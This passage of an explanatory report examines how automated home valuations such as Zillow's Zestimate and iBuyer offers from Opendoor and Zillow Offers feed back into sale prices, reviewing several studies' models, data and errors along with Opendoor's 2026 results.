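Buyers do the same. As they make offers and sellers respond, people learn from each other, and much of their private noise cancels out. In the simplest version of the theory, the variance of sale prices is one-sixth of the variance of private valuations. An error in the estimate does not cancel, because everyone has seen the same number. On average, the price is therefore the same mix of true value and estimate as in the one-home loop of the first section. Subtracting the price from the estimate gives the measured error:

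estimate − price = (1 − α) × (estimate − true value)

Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and its estimate is $420,000, so the true error is $20,000 whatever α is. Here α is the fraction of that error that passes into the sale price. If α is 0.15, the home sells for $403,000 and the measured error is $17,000. If α is 0.8, it sells for $416,000 and the measured error is $4,000. If α is 1, it sells for $420,000 and the measured error is zero.

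The noise in individual sales works the other way, because it makes even a perfect estimate miss some sale prices. Malik and Manzoor's full formula includes it:

measured variance = (1 − α)² × (true error variance + one-sixth of private variance)

If nobody relies on the model, its measured error is therefore slightly larger than its true error. With a typical true error of $20,000 and private valuations that typically miss by $10,000, the measured error would be about $20,400. Very little reliance is enough to reverse this, since in this example the measured error drops below the true error once α passes 0.02.

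Reliance also affects which model engineers choose. In the theory, a valuation model sorts homes into groups and values each home at the average recent sale price in its group. Smaller groups capture more of the differences between homes, but each average comes from fewer sales. Because reliance makes sale prices less noisy, small groups score better in tests than they otherwise would. Engineers who trust the test scores will pick a model that bases each estimate on fewer sales.

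### How apparent accuracy raises reliance

The second part of the theory explains where α comes from. Malik and Manzoor assume that people know roughly how noisy their own valuations are, read the model's published error, and weight the two accordingly:

α = private variance ÷ (private variance + measured variance)

This weighting is the best way to combine two independent guesses if the published error is correct. In the example, people's own valuations of a $1 million home are off by $10,000, and the company reports an error of $20,000 before it publishes any estimates. People start with a reliance of 0.2 on the company's estimates. That reduces the measured error by a fifth, to $16,000, so they raise their reliance to 0.28. This repeats until reliance settles at 0.5 and the measured error at $10,000, while the true error is still about $18,700.

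That example lies exactly on a boundary. The table applies the same formulas to a better model and a worse one, again with private errors of $10,000 and with the true error held fixed.

| Round | Reliance on the better model | Its measured error | Reliance on the worse model | Its measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 | $15,000 | 0 | $30,000 |
| 1 | 0.31 | $10,400 | 0.10 | $27,000 |
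| 2 | 0.48 | $7,800 | 0.12 | $26,400 |
| 3 | 0.62 | $5,700 | 0.13 | $26,200 |
| 5 | 0.88 | $1,800 | 0.13 | $26,200 |
| 7 | 0.998 | $30 | 0.13 | $26,200 |

To find the boundary, let R be the measured variance before publication divided by the private variance. In equilibrium, the reliance that people choose must produce the measured error on which they based it:

(1 − α)² × R = (1 − α) ÷ α

One solution is always α = 1. Any other solution must satisfy α(1 − α) = 1/R, and α(1 − α) is never more than one quarter, so full reliance is the only equilibrium if R is below 4. This means the model's typical error starts out less than twice that of people's own judgement. People can therefore end up relying completely on a model that is worse than they are, and improving the model makes this more likely.

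Sale prices become less accurate because the market corrects independent mistakes but not shared ones. For the better model in the table, the theory gives a typical gap between sale price and true value of about $4,100 with no reliance, $7,500 at α = 0.5 and $14,400 at α = 1.

Sellers still gain on average, according to Malik and Manzoor, because buyers and sellers who agree from the start waste less time. But each seller's price depends more on chance, so a risk-averse seller can end up worse off. This risk affects a company that trades hundreds of homes less, because its good and bad prices average out. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* also found that sellers gained from the Zestimate, but it left out retraining.

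The spiral requires people to take the published error at face value and nearly everyone to use the estimate. If people knew the true error and weighted the estimate by that, higher reliance would no longer make them trust the model more. In one version of Malik and Manzoor's model, limited trust or adoption scales reliance down, so with a scaling factor of 0.4, α can never exceed 0.4. They also simulate markets with 40% and 90% adoption, in which overconfidence repeatedly builds up and collapses, more severely at 90%.

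### Whether the true error grows too

Malik and Manzoor also argue that reliance increases the true error and that sale prices can become "entirely erratic", but their derivation, as written, does not support this.

In their model, the true error has three sources. Home values drift between rounds of training, homes in the same group differ in ways the valuation model does not account for, and each estimate averages a limited number of sales. Reliance affects only the third source. It reduces the noise in each sale, which makes the average more accurate, but it also carries the previous round's errors into the new prices.

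The preprint's equation 14 drops the carried-over errors as negligible. That leaves only the reduction in noise, so the true error should fall as reliance rises. Equation 15 restates the result as the error without reliance plus an extra term. The algebra gives a minus sign instead, and the proposition that reliance raises the true error depends on the plus sign.

EconPapers, a catalogue of economics research, dates *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* to February 2023 and lists no later version. A web page on related research, *ai in housing market*, lists five conference presentations of the work between June 2022 and April 2023 but no journal version.

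The sign matters to the logic but has almost no effect on the size of the error. With 25 sales per group, a true error of $20,000 and private errors of $10,000, the disputed term raises or lowers the true error at full reliance by about $17. Restoring the carried-over errors that Malik and Manzoor dropped would raise it by about $400. Neither change would make prices erratic.

A bigger problem is that the derivation treats the carried-over errors of homes in one group as independent, in which case averaging 25 sales would cancel most of them. But in the theory, all the homes in a group have the same estimate. If that estimate is $20,000 too high for the group as a whole, every sale price is too high by α × $20,000, and so is the average. Averaging cancels only the part of the error that comes from differences between the homes.

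The part that the homes share follows a simple rule:

next shared error = α × current shared error + new drift

If drift typically moves a group's value by s in each round, independently of earlier rounds, the shared error settles at a typical size of s ÷ √(1 − α²). The measured error is (1 − α) times the shared error. The table shows both errors for a drift of 3% per round, excluding noise in individual sales.

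| Reliance (α) | True error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.15 | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | grows without limit | 0% |

Treating the shared estimate correctly therefore restores Malik and Manzoor's conclusion. The true error rises with reliance while the measured error falls. At full reliance, prices gradually move away from values, and the typical true error would be 15% after 25 rounds. But the effect is large only when reliance is high, and at a reliance of 0.15 it is too small to notice.

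The correction also makes full reliance harder to reach, because some of the extra true error appears in the measured error and discourages people from relying on the model. If all of a model's error came from shared drift, full reliance would be the only equilibrium for models less than about 1.4 times as inaccurate as people's own judgement, rather than less than about twice as inaccurate.

The result is compatible with the fading errors that Fu and colleagues simulated. Each error in the table also fades if α is below 1, but new drift occurs before the old errors disappear.

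Malik and Manzoor think a segment of the housing market could stay mispriced for some time. In their example, a dozen inflated sales of homes of 1,500 to 2,000 square feet in a single Austin neighbourhood raise the estimates, and owners then refuse to sell for less. Eventually so few homes sell at those prices that people stop trusting the estimates. Malik and Manzoor do not predict a nationwide price bubble, because they expect overpriced and underpriced homes to balance out across the market.

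### What the Zillow data show

Malik and Manzoor measured two links of the loop, using data on Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from 2019 and early 2020. To measure reliance, they compared the Zestimate people saw when a home was listed with the value Zillow's updated algorithm later produced for the same home and date. They treated the difference as the original Zestimate's error. They matched homes whose Zestimates had been too high with similar homes whose Zestimates had been too low.

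The Zestimates were 7.1% too high on average in one group and 7.1% too low in the other, a gap of 14.2 percentage points. Homes in the first group sold for 2.2% more, which gives the reliance of about 0.15 mentioned in the previous section. Reliance ranged from about 0.1 for large homes to 0.5 for small ones.

For list prices, the difference was only 1.4%, about a tenth of the gap in Zestimates. Fu and colleagues found a far stronger effect in the same three cities, with list prices changing by 0.58% to 0.73% for each 1% change in the Zestimate. One possible reason is that Malik and Manzoor's estimate of 0.15 may be too low. They had to assume that the recalculated values contained no information from after the listing date. If Zillow's new algorithm had used a home's list or sale price, the recalculated value would have moved toward that price, and controlling for that value would hide some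 of the original Zestimate's influence.

Sale prices also affect Zestimates. Zillow displays a few comparable homes on each home's page, and Malik and Manzoor studied how Zillow chose them for 1,346 houses in three zip codes in and around Pittsburgh. Nearly all the comparables had sold within the past year, were within two kilometres of the house and had between half and twice its floor area. When a new sale raised the average price of a home's comparables by 1%, the home's Zestimate rose by 0.66% to 0.83%.

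They conclude that if one home sells for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rise by $2,000 or more. That is at the high end of what their estimates imply. With four or five comparables per home, one such sale raises the comparables' average price by $2,000 to $2,500 and the Zestimate by about $1,300 to $2,100. The real algorithm may also use hundreds of comparables, though Zillow displays only five to ten, according to Fu and colleagues.

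The strength of the loop is the product of the two links. If all recent sale prices in an area are 1% too high, Zestimates there rise by roughly 0.75%, and at a reliance of 0.15 the next sale prices rise by about 0.11%. Nearly nine-tenths of the error disappears in one round, and more than half would disappear even at a reliance of 0.5.

There is little sign of the spiral toward full reliance. Malik and Manzoor cite older surveys in which homeowners misjudged their homes' values by 5.3%, 14% and 16%. If the Zestimate's error is about 7%, their weighting formula gives a starting reliance of between 0.36 and 0.84. These error figures are not strictly comparable, but all three survey errors are large enough that the theory predicts full reliance eventually. By 2019, Zillow had been publishing estimates for 13 years, and measured reliance was still about 0.15. Zillow's error for off-market homes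 has not fallen sharply either.

Malik and Manzoor also have not shown that people rely more on an estimate when it is displayed with more confidence. They state that reliance varies with the width of the range Zillow shows around a Zestimate, but their regressions break the effect down only by the home's size and value. Fu and colleagues found that this range narrows sharply once a home is listed, yet buyers respond only weakly to the Zestimate. This is some evidence against the theory, although buyers at that point also have a list price to go by.

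As an illustration of overconfidence, Malik and Manzoor point to an algorithm update that Zillow announced on June 15, 2021.

| Zestimates around the June 2021 update | Three months before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the displayed range | 22.7% | 24.7% |
| Average error | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Error that 95% of estimates stayed within | 23.4% | 16.4% |

After the update, Zillow's estimates became more accurate, but the ranges it displayed became wider. Malik and Manzoor suggest that the old ranges had been too narrow and that the update corrected them. They add that this makes their theory plausible but does not confirm it.

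The figures may point to a different fault. A range 22.7% wide extends about 11% either side of the estimate, but one estimate in twenty missed the sale price by more than 23%. If Zillow meant the range to contain nearly all sale prices, it was too narrow even for the errors that were measured. A company could discover this fault from its own records, whereas in Malik and Manzoor's theory the records show no problem.

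### Correcting the reported error

A company that knew how much people relied on its estimates, α, could correct its measured error by dividing it by 1 − α, if we ignore the noise in individual sales. With a reliance of 0.15, a measured error of $17,000 becomes a true error of $20,000.

Malik and Manzoor suggest measuring reliance on the estimates by hiding them for some randomly chosen homes and comparing those homes' sale prices with the rest, but buyers may draw conclusions from a missing estimate. The company could also add small random errors to some estimates and measure how much sale prices change in response. Websites often run experiments like this, but Malik and Manzoor expect that public scrutiny could rule it out for homes.

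The correction is least reliable when α is high, which is also when it is most needed. Suppose the measured error is $4,000 and the company believes α is 0.8, which implies a true error of $20,000. If α is really 0.7, the true error is about $13,300, and if it is 0.9, the true error is $40,000. At full reliance, the measured error contains no information about the true one.

Another option is to train the model only on homes whose estimates nobody could see. This would also keep the model's own errors out of its training data, but some homes would have to go without a published estimate, and their owners could still look up the estimate for the house next door.

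All these methods require the company to hide or distort some of the information that attracts visitors. Malik and Manzoor doubt that a company would do this willingly if it earns money from advertising or from trading homes. Owners face a similar conflict, because each would like the model to learn from homes without published estimates but gains nothing from having their own estimate hidden.

### Estimates that act as a price floor

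In Malik and Manzoor's model, errors are as likely to lower a price as to raise it. By contrast, the Florida paper *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* argues that errors in either direction push prices up. It assumes a lasting seller's market in which no home sells for less than its published estimate.

In their valuation model, a house's value is the sum of a fixed building value and a location value that changes over time. For example, two neighbouring houses might each have a location worth $100,000 and a building worth $200,000.

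- **The estimate is too low.** The model values the first building at $190,000, so its estimate for the house is $290,000. Buyers who visit can see that the house is worth $300,000 and pay that. Because the building value is fixed, the model attributes the extra $10,000 to the location, and the estimate for the second house rises to $310,000.
- **The estimate is too high.** The model values the first building at $210,000, so the house sells for its estimate of $310,000. The owner of the second house knows that the first was worth only $300,000, concludes that the market has risen and sells for $310,000. The model had valued the second house at $300,000, so it again raises the location value by $10,000.

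The same thing happens each time the misvalued house sells and a neighbour follows. The ratchet comes directly from the pricing rule:

price = location value + the larger of (model's building value, owner's building value)

Here the owner's figure includes any adjustment for recent sales nearby. After each sale, the model sets the location value to the price minus its own building value. By the rule above, this never lowers the location value. If the owner's figure always set the price, overestimates would lower the location value as often as underestimates raised it.

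The researchers simulated a square city of about a million homes, each selling every five and a half years on average. Total market value rose in proportion to the size of the model's errors, and faster when each sale affected homes farther away. The simulated buyers never ran out of money. The researchers say a shortage of money could slow or temporarily stop the rise, but they expect prices to settle at a different level than they would without the estimates.

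The researchers propose publishing estimates only for homes whose owners agree. Other homes would have no floor, and their sales would not lead neighbours to raise their prices. The researchers expect this to remove at most the half of the effect that comes from overestimates, and report that their simulations support this. Their formulas as printed suggest a larger benefit, because without a floor, an overvalued home sells for less than its estimate, which lowers the location value and offsets the effect of an undervalued home.

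The preprint linked Zillow to 12 years of almost continuous price increases. In the more modest conference version, *Game Theoretic Analysis of the Feedback Loop*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) write that the coincidence has led others to look for a connection, and that an opt-in rule "may help partially reduce an inflationary pressure". The timing is weak evidence in any case, because Zillow was already publishing estimates when the US housing market collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

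### Testing the assumptions

Silaghi and colleagues object that Fu and colleagues let errors in opposite directions cancel out. This fairly describes the simulation, in which overestimates and underestimates affect prices equally. Fu and colleagues did not estimate the two effects separately, so their results do not show whether the real effects are equal.

Malik and Manzoor's matched homes offer a rough test of whether estimates act as a floor on sale prices. If they did, homes with Zestimates 7.1% too high would sell for 7.1% too much, while those with Zestimates 7.1% too low would sell for what they were worth. Sale prices would then differ by about 7%, but they differed by 2.2%. The data fit a floor only for small homes, where the difference was 7.5%. However, the sales date from before the pandemic boom, and 81% of homes in their data sold below list price, so this was hardly the seller's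 market that the theory assumes.

The ratchet also depends on a valuation model that never revises its building values. If an ordinary AVM repeatedly undervalued brick houses, it would give brick more weight after its next recalibration.

| What decides whether errors last | Errors fade if | Errors last or build up if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | α is well below 1 | α is close to 1 | About 0.15 on average, though the results of Fu and colleagues leave room for up to 0.8 |
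| Effect of displayed accuracy | It barely changes reliance | It keeps raising reliance | No direct test, but reliance was still low after 13 years |
| Estimates as a floor | Homes often sell below their estimates | Homes never do | The 2019 data fit a floor only for small homes; no test in a boom |
| Retraining | It corrects the value of each feature | It attributes every surprise to location | Ordinary recalibration adjusts the features too |
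| New shared errors | They are rare | They arrive every round and reliance is high | No test |

The effect of displayed accuracy would be the easiest of these to test. Zillow could leave its Zestimates unchanged but randomly assign homes to display a wider or narrower range around them, then compare how closely sale prices follow the Zestimates in the two groups.

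## Opendoor and the problem of buying homes at a model's price

An owner can ignore a Zestimate, but an iBuyer's offer becomes the sale price once the owner accepts it, so reliance (α) in that sale is 1. However, iBuyers buy only a small share of the homes in any city, and they have to resell each one to an ordinary buyer. If the model overvalued a home, the firm usually finds out within months and bears the loss.

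### The price of a quick sale

Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, started buying homes in Phoenix in 2014. An owner describes her home online and gets a cash offer, often within hours. If she accepts, the firm inspects the home, deducts a service fee and the cost of repairs, and pays her within weeks. It then does light repairs and lists the home as any other seller would.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) estimates what owners give up by selling to an iBuyer. It uses deed records and listings from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta, to compare about 6,000 purchases by five iBuyers with sales of similar homes in the same zip code and quarter. The iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers, a spread of about 5%. They also charged sellers a fee of 6.5% to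 7.5%, while real estate agents typically charged 6% or less.

Suppose a home would sell for $250,000 on the open market. After a 6% commission, the owner would keep $235,000. At the average discount, an iBuyer pays $241,000, and after a 7% fee the owner keeps about $224,100. The owner gives up about $10,900 to avoid listing the home, which would take 91 days on average to sell. The iBuyer resells the home for $254,000, which leaves it $29,900 to cover repairs, commissions on the resale, property tax, staff and interest.

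The discount could arise because iBuyers buy worse homes. Buchak and colleagues reply that a worse home would also resell for less, and that iBuyers' listings mention renovations less often than other sellers' do. This reply is persuasive for noisy streets and bad views, which a new owner can't fix, but less so for worn carpets and old paint, which a firm can replace without advertising a renovation.

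In August 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Opendoor would pay $62 million to settle charges that its advertising had misled sellers. According to the FTC, the company had promised offers at market value and lower costs than a conventional sale, but its offers were below market value on average and its costs were higher. The FTC alleged that most people who sold to Opendoor got thousands of dollars less than they would have on the open market. Opendoor disputed the allegations and said they concerned marketing from 2017 to 2019. The discount and fees that Buchak and colleagues measured, partly in the same years, support the FTC's account. The FTC objected to what Opendoor told sellers, so a firm that openly offered less than market value in return for speed would not have faced the same charge.

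Holding homes is expensive because iBuyers borrow most of the money to buy them. Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026) reports that at the end of June 2026 the company owned homes worth $1.85 billion on its books and owed $1.76 billion in debt backed by its assets. Its interest for the quarter was $29 million, or about 2% of the average value of the homes it held. Taking six months to resell a home instead of three therefore adds interest of about 2% of the home's value, a large part of a 5% spread.

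### Sellers who know more than the model

Three homes look identical in a firm's data, but their owners know the homes are worth $285,000, $300,000 and $315,000. The model values each home at $300,000, which is correct on average, and the firm offers each owner that amount. The owner of the best home refuses. The other two accept, so the firm pays $300,000 for homes worth $292,500 on average. This is *adverse selection*, in which sellers who know more than the buyer accept mainly the offers that are too high.

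A lower offer does not solve the problem by itself. If the firm offers $292,500, the owner of the $300,000 home also refuses, and the firm overpays by $7,500 for the one home it gets. The business is possible because some owners will accept less than their home is worth in order to sell quickly. The table compares owners in no hurry with owners who would each give up $15,000 for a quick sale.

| Offer | Homes the firm gets if nobody is in a hurry | Average gain per home | Homes it gets if owners would give up $15,000 | Average gain per home |
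|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | The two cheaper ones | −$7,500 | All three | $0 |
| $292,500 | The cheapest | −$7,500 | The two cheaper ones | $0 |
| $285,000 | The cheapest | $0 | The two cheaper ones | $7,500 |

These gains are before fees and costs. Even in the profitable case, the firm fails to buy the best home. Its offers are well below market value on average, so a firm can underpay most of its sellers, as the FTC alleged, and still lose money on the homes it misjudged.

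Standard accuracy tests do not detect adverse selection. If all three homes eventually sold on the open market, an analyst comparing the model's estimates with their sale prices would find no bias. The bias appears only among the homes whose owners accepted. A firm can look for it by tracking the homes it failed to buy. If those homes regularly sell for more than the model's estimate, while the homes it bought resell for less, its sellers have information that the model lacks.

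Buchak and colleagues found signs of this in the deed records. iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the homes that are hardest to value from recorded features, where an owner's private knowledge matters most.

### Speed against precision

An iBuyer could learn more about each home by inspecting it at length, but then it could no longer buy quickly. Buchak and colleagues argue that this trade-off explains how iBuyers set prices and which homes they buy.

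Using only a home's recorded features, its zip code and the quarter of sale, they could explain over 80% of the variation in prices when an iBuyer was involved and 68% when none was. They infer that iBuyers price by formula, while other buyers also respond to things a formula misses, such as a neglected house next door. But the same data also explain iBuyers' resale prices better than prices in sales without an iBuyer, even though ordinary buyers help set those resale prices. Some of the good fit must therefore come from the homes, which are unusually easy to value.

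iBuyers choose such homes deliberately. They mostly bought fairly new houses on modest plots for $100,000 to $250,000. To measure how hard each home was to value, Buchak and colleagues fitted a pricing formula to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, so that iBuyers' own prices could not affect the measure. Even in cities where they were active, iBuyers bought nothing in the quarter of homes with the largest expected pricing errors. They also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months, although the owners of those homes presumably had the most to gain from a quick buyer.

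Buchak and colleagues built a search model to separate these forces. In this simulated market, buyers and sellers take time to find each other. Owners become unhappy with their homes at random, and half of them are in a hurry to move. Each can list her home or sell it to an iBuyer, which closes in 15 days. About 11% of homes have a hidden fault. The owner knows about it and an ordinary buyer's inspection would reveal it, but the iBuyer gets only an imperfect signal of it. The researchers fitted the model to data from 2018, then changed one feature at a time.

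| Simulated iBuyer | Share of home sales |
|---|---|
| As fitted to 2018 | About 5% |
| Takes 90 days to close | About 0% |
| Takes 10 days longer to close, with the same accuracy | Under 1% |
| Just as fast, but with a much poorer signal | Under 2% |
| Can rent out its homes while they are for sale | About 14% |
| Has perfect technology | 20% |

Speed matters most because nearly all the sellers are in a hurry. Renting out the houses helps because an empty house earns nothing and damage such as a roof leak goes unnoticed. Even with perfect technology, four-fifths of sales would still be between ordinary buyers and sellers.

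The order of the percentages is more reliable than their exact values. In the fitted model, a hidden fault costs only $1,490 to repair, about 0.6% of a $250,000 home. Zillow's median error for homes off the market is over ten times larger. Buchak and colleagues take the low figure to mean that iBuyers detect the serious faults or write contracts that protect against them, and argue that small errors still matter because margins are thin. But the model has no homes that are much better than they look, such as the $315,000 home in the example, so it leaves out some of the error in real offers.

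The model also predicts that in a boom, when ordinary listings sell in about 30 days, owners have little reason to accept a discount and the iBuyer's market share falls almost to zero. Roughly 80% of the homes it buys believing them sound have a hidden fault. A firm that keeps growing in such a market, as Zillow did before it closed its loss-making home-buying business in 2021, has to overpay for homes.

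### Whether sale prices teach a model to overestimate

Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets (2026), in *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model*, describe another source of overvaluation, which would exist even if sellers knew nothing the model didn't. A seller with several bids takes the highest. If each bidder misjudges the home's value by a random amount, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it. A model trained on sale prices therefore learns what winning bidders paid, which is more than the average bidder thought the home was worth.

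If *n* bidders make independent errors, spread evenly between −σ and +σ, the winning bid exceeds the home's value on average by

σ × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose a home is worth $300,000 and bidders misjudge it by up to 5% either way. The average winning bid is $305,000 with two bidders, $309,000 with four, and about $312,300 with ten.

This does not by itself hurt an iBuyer, because the firm resells its homes through the same kind of bidding. If its model was trained on sales with four bidders and four people bid on the resale, the firm should expect to get the model's price of $309,000. The extra $9,000 also isn't part of what this report calls the true error, since the home would have sold for $309,000 without any model. Some of the $9,000 may not be a mistake, because the highest bidder may work nearby or like the garden, and so value the home more than the others do.

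The firm loses money when a home draws fewer bidders at resale than similar homes did in the training data. If four bidders become two, the expected price falls from $309,000 to $305,000, even though nobody's opinion of the home has changed. This 1.3% loss is about a quarter of a typical spread. A model trained in a boom therefore predicts prices that are too high for the slower market that follows. The firm can also be the bidder that overestimates a home's value. If an owner collects offers from two iBuyers whose models make independent errors of up to 5%, the higher offer will be 1.7% too high on average.

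Arbuzov and colleagues are more worried about what happens when winning bids feed into later valuations. In one of their simulations, prices reached 421 times the homes' fair value, although every bidder's errors averaged zero. But their bidders always start from the latest market value and add an error to it, which gives that value full weight, or a reliance of 1. The result depends heavily on this weight. With four bidders and errors of up to 5%, prices settle 3% above value if nobody uses past prices, 3.5% above at a reliance of 0.15, and 17% above at 0.8. They rise without limit only when reliance is above about 0.97. The simulated buyers also never run out of money or learn from past sales.

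As a remedy, Arbuzov and colleagues suggest predicting the median sale price instead of the mean, but in their own formula this slightly increases the overestimate. With four bidders, the median winning bid is 3.4% above the home's value, while the mean is 3% above it. They also propose using all the bids, not only the winning ones. This would address the cause, but public records don't include losing bids.

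They consider Zillow's losses as consistent with bad timing, operational mistakes or limits on capital as with their theory, so they do not offer it as an explanation.

### How much iBuyers move local prices

In 2018, according to Buchak and colleagues, iBuyers bought about 6% of the homes sold in Phoenix, 4% in Las Vegas and Gwinnett County, and 2% in Orlando and Dallas. Industry estimates put their national share at between 1% and 2% at its peak in 2021, and it has since fallen. Opendoor bought 4,865 homes in the third quarter of 2026, about one in 200 if Americans sold roughly a million homes in those three months. Its much smaller rival Offerpad had 324 transactions in the same quarter (Johansen, 2026, *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

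Each home that passes through an iBuyer produces two recorded sales within a few months, and other valuation models can use both as comparable sales. The iBuyer typically pays 3.6% less than the price of similar homes and resells for 1.6% more. If purchases and resales each make up 6% of a city's sales, as may have been roughly true in Phoenix, together they lower the average recorded price by only about 0.1%. They could even raise the estimates of a model that learns only from listings, because many owners who sell to an iBuyer never list their homes.

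An error in the iBuyer's own model would matter more. Suppose the model values every home in a neighbourhood 5% too high and the firm buys 6% of the homes sold there. If nobody else reacts, the neighbourhood's average sale price rises by 0.3%. Reliance across the neighbourhood is then 0.06, less than half the 0.15 that Malik and Manzoor measured for the Zestimate.

That figure would rise, however, because offers that are 5% too high more than cancel the usual discount, so more owners accept them. If the firm's share rose to 30%, the same mistake would raise the average price by 1.5%. Owners might also use a generous offer as a minimum when they negotiate with ordinary buyers, an effect that would not appear in the iBuyer's own transactions. The main limit is resale, because an iBuyer that overpays has to find someone else who will pay as much, whereas a website that publishes an estimate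 loses nothing directly when a buyer overpays. In the data of Buchak and colleagues, iBuyers typically held a home for about 100 days, so a firm could make the same mistake for a few months before the losses became clear.

iBuyers could also raise prices without any error in their models. If owners know that they can sell quickly when they need to, a home is worth more to them. In the search model, the arrival of iBuyers raises prices by 0.8% for this reason. To check this against real sales, Buchak and colleagues looked at homes that sold repeatedly without an iBuyer's involvement. They estimated that prices rise by 1.4% for each percentage point of market share that iBuyers gain, and report that this is close to the model's prediction of 1.6%.

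The match appears to rest on an arithmetic error. The figure of 1.6 comes from dividing the 0.8% price rise by the iBuyers' 4.88% share, but the correct result is 0.16. The measured effect is therefore almost nine times the predicted one. The model also underpredicts the effect on selling times. It predicts a rise of 0.14% in the chance of selling within two weeks, while the data show a rise of 1.57%.

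Taken literally, the measured effect means that iBuyers raised Phoenix prices by over 8%, which is hard to believe because they bought only one in 17 homes and soon resold them. The study's method uses the physical features of local housing to predict where iBuyers would buy. It fails if newer, standardised houses were gaining value faster in those years for other reasons. The predicted effect, about 1% in Phoenix, is more plausible, but it comes from the simulation, not observed prices.

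There is better evidence that iBuyers affect the gap between what Black and white buyers pay. In *Attenuating Racial Price Differentials in the Housing Market*, Cheng, Forman and Liu matched deed records for about 1.5 million sales in Phoenix, Atlanta and four Texas metropolitan areas from 2004 to 2020 with mortgage applications, which record the borrower's race. They compared prices for the same home at different times and found that Black buyers paid 1% to 4% more than white buyers for comparable housing. The gap largely disappeared when the seller was an iBuyer, but in Atlanta and Texas it did not disappear when the seller was a flipper, someone who buys homes to resell them soon afterwards.

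Cheng and colleagues suggest that iBuyers remove some of what makes searching and bargaining harder for Black buyers. The homes are empty, so people can tour them when they like without meeting the seller. The firm also has a sales target and no attachment to the house. Cheng and colleagues still found the result, though slightly weaker, when they matched iBuyers' homes with similar ones.

It is less clear that buying from an iBuyer itself closes the gap. Cheng and colleagues estimated that effect separately from the effect of iBuyers being active in the market. The market effect was significant everywhere, but the effect of the sale was significant only in Phoenix. Competition from iBuyers might lead other sellers to treat buyers more equally, or iBuyers might choose places where the gap was already shrinking. The study covers only people who bought with a mortgage.

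### Opendoor in 2026

Over the past year, Opendoor has bought homes much faster than it has sold them. The table uses the company's figures up to June 2026. The third-quarter figures come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing with US regulators.

| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes held at the end | For sale over 120 days | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
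| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 3,139 | 51% | 7.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 2,867 | 33% | 7.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 3,420 | 10% | 10.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 5,459 | 9% | 9.7% |
| Q3 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | about 7,600 | 18% | 3.7% |

The expansion began after Opendoor relaunched under a new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian. Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* announced that the company was becoming a software and AI company. In Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026), Nejatian credited the company's progress to more accurate pricing, faster resales and disciplined selection of homes. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) described the homes bought in late 2025 and January 2026 as the company's best cash purchases outside the pandemic years.

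The figures to June show more about the company's costs than about the accuracy of its model. Opendoor reported that its operating expense per home bought fell from $8,400 to $3,000 in a year. It spent $5 million on marketing in the second quarter and signed 6,908 contracts to buy homes, whereas in a 2022 quarter with over 6,000 contracts it spent $81 million. Its table of operating metrics includes no measure of valuation error. A surge in contracts signed with little marketing is not clear evidence of a better product, because owners also accept more readily when a model overvalues their homes.

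The share of homes on the market for over 120 days is a closer check on pricing, since overpriced homes tend to sit unsold. But a firm can lower this share by buying many new homes. New purchases alone don't explain the fall from 51% to 9%, because Opendoor must also have sold many of its older homes to get there. The rise to 18% in the third quarter is more worrying, since new purchases were still pulling the share down. At its third-quarter sales pace, Opendoor would need over eight months to sell the homes it held at the end of September.

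24/7 Wall St. reports a net loss of $218 million for that quarter, on revenue of $1.02 billion. The loss included $96 million in stock-based pay and a $53 million reduction in the recorded value of unsold homes. Without that write-down, the gross margin would have been about 8.9%. In August, Opendoor had forecast revenue growth of at least 20% from a year earlier, but revenue grew 11.7%. It had also said its path to profit did not depend on a recovery in the housing market. By November, management was behind its profit goal and cited a slower market.

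The write-down shows that Opendoor expected to lose money on some of its homes, but it doesn't show why. The model may have overvalued them, sellers may have known about faults, or prices may have fallen after the purchase, which is drift. There was some drift. Johansen reports that mortgage rates rose rapidly late in the quarter and slowed Offerpad's sales too. Offerpad responded by buying fewer homes, while Opendoor's purchases for the whole quarter were its highest in over a year.

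Under Opendoor's Cash Now, More Later programme, a seller gets some money at once and more after the resale. Opendoor says this puts substantially less of its capital at risk on each home. It also reduces the risk of adverse selection, because sellers have less to gain from knowing more about their homes than the model does. In the three-home example, suppose the firm pays each owner $255,000 up front and passes on the rest of the resale price, minus its fees. The owner of the $285,000 home then gains nothing from the model's mistake, and the owner of the $315,000 home has less reason to refuse. But sellers wait for part of their money and share the risk that prices fall before the resale, so they get less of the speed and certainty that made them willing to accept a discount.

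## The closure of Zillow Offers in 2021

In 2018 Zillow entered the same business as Opendoor, buying homes under the name Zillow Offers. It closed the operation in November 2021 after paying more for thousands of homes than it expected to resell them for. Zillow Offers is an obvious case to examine for a feedback loop, because the same company published estimates, bought homes at prices based on a model and collected data on the resulting sales. Zillow's accounts show a forecasting error that was largely common across its homes. There is no published evidence that Zillow's purchases caused this error, and rough arithmetic suggests that they explain only a small part of it.

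### From launch to closure

At first, an algorithm and a team of pricing analysts set Zillow's offers together, according to a court order that Zillow (2026) attached to a petition to the US Supreme Court. From early 2021, the Zestimate on Zillow's website also served as the company's initial cash offer for eligible homes, though Zillow could still change the offer after a closer look at the home.

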